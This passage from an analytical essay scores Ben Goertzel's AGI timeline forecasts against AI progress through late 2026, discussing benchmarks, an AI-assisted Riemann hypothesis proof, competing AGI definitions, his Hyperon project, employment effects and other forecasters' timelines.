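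Events since then have favored people who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that AI researchers, like Todd himself, had expected too little, and that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress even more. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. These results make Novella's 20 to 30 years look too cautious, especially since he gave no calculation for it. They are much weaker evidence for 2029, because progress over 18 months doesn't show how much work remains. The quantum computer remark was also less damning than Novella thought, since any honest forecaster has to allow for being wrong. But Goertzel should have said how likely he thought that was.

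### His forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Using AI tools in his own work gave Goertzel a new reason for optimism. He told Nielson that before breakfast that morning he had used them to write about ten programs, each testing a version of an algorithm he had invented. Each program would have taken him half a day without the tools. He estimated that they made this kind of prototyping 20 to 50 times faster, and he regarded AI that helps build AI as what one would expect in the "endgame" before a Singularity. But the speedup is his own impression, and it covers only one part of research. Someone still has to devise a good algorithm and find out whether it works at scale.

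His best guess in January 2026 was 2027 or 2028, one to three years earlier than the dates he had favored in Panama. By June, his date was 2029 again, according to Shapira's chapter heading. These dates don't seem to move steadily earlier or later, and all of them fall within the margin he gave Nielson.

Goertzel's estimate of the gap between AGI and superintelligence has changed more clearly. In 2015 he said only that it would be significantly shorter than Kurzweil's 16 years, and in 2024 he said it would be a few years. Another of Shapira's chapter headings gives it as "a matter of months."

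In September 2026 he was using GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. By his own standard, human-level AGI had apparently not arrived.

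## How the forecasts compare with AI in December 2026

Two of Goertzel's forecasts were for 2025 or earlier. In 2013 he predicted human-level AI by 2025, and in 2017 he expected toddler-level AGI between 2023 and 2025. Neither came true, but AI has improved so much in 2026 that the first forecast looks less far off than it did a year ago. His preferred way of building AGI has held up less well than his dates.

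### What AI could do at the deadlines

At the end of 2025, AI could do some things few people can. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the best systems solved about 41% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. They also completed about 73% of the simple computer tasks in the OSWorld test.

They were far worse at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) that October, the best agent scored 2.5%. A few months later, Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI tried to get AI to do his job, but it failed every task, as Hong, Burnham and Bye recall in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026).

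Goertzel's 2013 forecast missed by a wide margin. In late 2025, he himself told Nielson that the AI tools speeding up his research were "not remotely AGI."

The toddler forecast is harder to score. By 2025 a chatbot could answer almost any question about blocks or spilled juice better than a three-year-old, so AI might have passed the milestone early if everyday understanding is judged by conversation. But a toddler also keeps learning, whereas developers, as Goertzel pointed out to Nielson, train today's neural networks in one long batch and then release them as numbered versions. He wants a digital mind that continually updates itself.

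Goertzel had also planned for his AI toddler to have a robot body. The demonstrations he described from his field's 2025 conference included a little robot that drove around under the control of an uncertain-logic program. This fell far short of his plan, so the toddler forecast, as he originally meant it, missed too.

### What AI can do now

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of the company's AI model Claude. The work took about six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The proof is roughly 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day after Alpöge released it, the organizations behind Lean and its main mathematical library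 certified it as correct.

Alpöge guided much of the work. By his own account, summarized in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he started Claude on an easier version of the problem and then steered it toward a setting in which he thought two ideas could be combined. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof didn't exist when Claude was trained, so this is good evidence that Claude can go beyond what it has learned, which is the ability that matters most to Goertzel. It is weaker evidence that Claude can do this as well as a good mathematician working alone.

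ARC-AGI-3 tests a more limited version of the same ability, with unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The difference between the two setups suggests that performance still depends quite heavily on the software around the model.

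AI has also become much better at paid work. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The best agent a year earlier scored 2.5%. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the human professional on most projects.

Epoch AI applied a stricter test by giving six recent models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. This fits Goertzel's complaint in September that GPT-6 Astra lacked a creative spark.

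AI can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fall short of an Epoch employee, probably in part because some work is easier to grade. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. A formal proof is easy to grade because Lean can check it, but no program can check whether a model has picked the most important finding for a research report.

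### How the definition changes the score

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer." By that standard, Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged" AGI, because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. If he is right, Goertzel's 2013 forecast will be only a year or two late. But Mollick's definition excludes the physical world, dealing with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one of many tasks.

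*A Definition of AGI* sets a broader standard, the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A brilliant mathematician who couldn't do many ordinary mental tasks would not meet it, because it requires versatility as well as proficiency. The paper bases its scoring on an established theory of human mental abilities.

Goertzel defines AGI by a system's ability to generalize. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that a system able to do 95% of human jobs might count as AGI. Goertzel told Nielson that this is a different concept, because a system could do all those jobs after being trained in each one and still be unable to make big leaps beyond its training. AI could therefore put most people out of work without fulfilling his forecast, or fulfill it while being too slow or unreliable to employ.

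Nobody has agreed how large a leap this definition requires. Most people plainly could not have made Claude's suggestion in the Riemann proof, but Epoch's tests suggest that models still can't learn a job the way most people do. On balance, human-level AGI in Goertzel's sense has not arrived, though the case that it hasn't is much weaker than it was in December 2025.

### Chatbots, logic and Hyperon

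In his 2013 interview, Goertzel called chatbots "pretty much dead ends" for AGI. He also ranked mastering Go and proving theorems unaided above the achievements of Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

Goertzel chose good milestones. DeepMind's program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AI is now far better at proving theorems than it was in 2013. AI had human help with the Riemann proof, but some of the other mathematical results that VentureBeat describes came from a 16-year-old student running an AI pipeline on her laptop, which suggests that the human contribution can be fairly small.

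His remark about chatbots was reasonable when most of them followed scripts, but he missed that a system trained to continue text could learn to do much more than chat. In early 2024 he told Koetsier that LLMs reasoned too poorly to write, for example, a high-quality original scientific paper. They overcame that limitation in less than three years, at least in mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic released a paper written by Claude with a Lean-checked proof of a 1979 conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic problems, and OpenAI released its own proof at almost the same time.

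Goertzel could reply that these systems are no longer just LLMs. He made this point to Nielson in 2025, explaining that developers connect the model to a program that checks proofs for mathematics, and to one that runs the code and sends back the errors for coding. He said the real debate was whether an LLM would be at the center of an AGI with other tools around it, or whether something else would be at the center and use the LLM as a source of knowledge.

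He has a point. When Lean rejects a step and the model tries another, one kind of AI helps another that is stuck, a simple case of what he called cognitive synergy. But the LLM is at the center here. He told Chace that neural networks had surprised many people by learning to reason logically, but that logic engines would still do it better. In the recent proofs, the neural network searches for the argument and the logical software checks it, whereas Goertzel designed PLN, OpenCog's reasoning system, to draw the conclusions itself.

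Goertzel's own alternative has produced much less. He had announced a Hyperon prototype for early 2025. Later that year, he told Nielson that he had spent much of the previous three years on software to run methods other than neural networks at large scale. His team had used a probabilistic logic engine to generate new hypotheses from a biology database. It was also trying to scale up predictive coding, a way of training each artificial neuron independently so that a network can keep learning. He said that his wider research community had produced no amazing products and that its demonstrations were still small.

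He blamed this partly on money and tools. Nvidia had built extensive software for running neural networks on its chips, and nobody had done the same for his methods. He also argued that large companies tend to improve what already sells instead of trying something unfamiliar. Both explanations are plausible, so Hyperon's lack of results doesn't prove its design is wrong. But they would apply equally well if the design were wrong. Until Hyperon does something important that LLM-based systems can't, there is little reason to think AGI needs it.

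### Work and aging

Goertzel's prediction that machines would take over nearly all jobs is far from coming true. At the end of 2025, people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks, according to Todd, who also found no large effects on employment or GDP so far. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 16% of US employees said they used AI at work every day, and another 37% said they used it less often (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026).

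These figures show how far the actual use of AI lags behind its abilities, but they don't refute Goertzel, because he tied the takeover of jobs mainly to AGI. He has since allowed for the lag, telling Nielson that even after human-level AGI arrives, refitting tractors, factories and buses would take a "small integer number of years."

He also had a somewhat better answer than in 2015 for who would support people without work. In the United States, he expected voters to choose a universal basic income over homelessness. He saw no such solution for sub-Saharan Africa, where many governments could not afford a basic income, and feared that mass unemployment there could lead to terrorism and then to crackdowns in richer countries. His prediction for the United States assumes that voters will get their way, which seems optimistic given that he expects AGI to emerge from an arms race between "dictators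 or would-be dictators."

AI is already useful in medicine, though in ways that have little to do with ending aging. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and did so without raising more false alarms (Gommers et al., 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Goertzel expected the big medical advances to come from superintelligence and gave no year for them, so this forecast can't be scored yet.

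### Is 2029 still an early date?

Goertzel was on the optimistic side when he named 2029 or 2030 in Panama, but several prominent forecasters are now more optimistic than he was then. The forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its forecasts in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Shane Legg, whose definitions appear in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, raised his odds in November. The main exception is a panel surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

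| Who | What they are forecasting | When |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, March 2024 | AGI with roughly human-level general intelligence | Most likely 2029 or 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would prefer them alone to the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
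| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
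| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same definition | Median 2047, on the same condition |

The AI Futures Project uses a more demanding standard than Goertzel and expects AI to meet it sooner, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. Its main evidence is an estimate by METR, a group that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Goertzel reported a far larger speedup for his own prototypes, but the two figures are compatible because other parts of research limit overall progress.

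Much depends on this estimate. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an AI-driven speedup of at least 1.7 times by November was less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive model. The group couldn't say with confidence why the model had been wrong. Its error is a reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also to be careful with precise dates based on a hurried revision. Simple extrapolations in the same update gave dates for the AI researcher from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

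Legg's minimal AGI is a lower bar than Goertzel's "really smart human on their best day." Legg would count it as achieved only if a system passed tests of all the typical cognitive tasks, and if teams of people with full access to the system searched for months without finding a weak point. He expects full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years later. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Goertzel's standard falls between the two, so his date is roughly in line with Legg's view.

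The expert panel is much more cautious than its median of 2050 suggests, because that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened. If it did, the experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. Combining these figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and the chance reaches 50% only some time between 2050 and 2065.

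Some of the gap comes from the definition, which covers every desk job and limits the cost. Timing also contributes, since the survey closed on May 11, before the year's biggest mathematical results. The same experts expected the best AI to be able to do software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours on May 8, while the survey was still open. We can't tell from an error over a few months how wrong a forecast for 2050 is, but this one suggests that the panel was slow to adjust to the current pace.

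### Have optimists been better forecasters?

Over the past 18 months, AI has mostly advanced faster than forecasters expected, most clearly in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved with AI's help in November 2026. Todd thinks AI seems to have solved another that September, though he notes that formal validation could take several years. He had also expected AI to score 97% on the FrontierMath benchmark in 2030, and it had reached 94% by September 2026.

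Forecasts that covered only 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI found that the median forecaster had predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, which was almost exactly right, and had been fairly close on most other tests. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 20 points higher than expected. Forecasters who expected little change in employment or GDP by now were also right, so the optimists have been more accurate mainly about what AI can do.

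The most aggressive forecasters were still too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in their *AI 2027* scenario, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders predict for six months from now will happen in six to 18 months. Nobody has shown that this works over longer periods. If it did, Goertzel's March 2024 forecast of five or six years would become five to 18 years, and AGI would arrive between 2029 and 2042.

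Todd's comparison supports Goertzel's recent forecasts more than his older ones. An optimist who predicts every year that AGI is about a decade away will look far-sighted once progress speeds up, even if the first few deadlines have passed. Goertzel was right to expect much faster progress than most experts did, but his 2013 forecast of human-level AI by 2025 was wrong.
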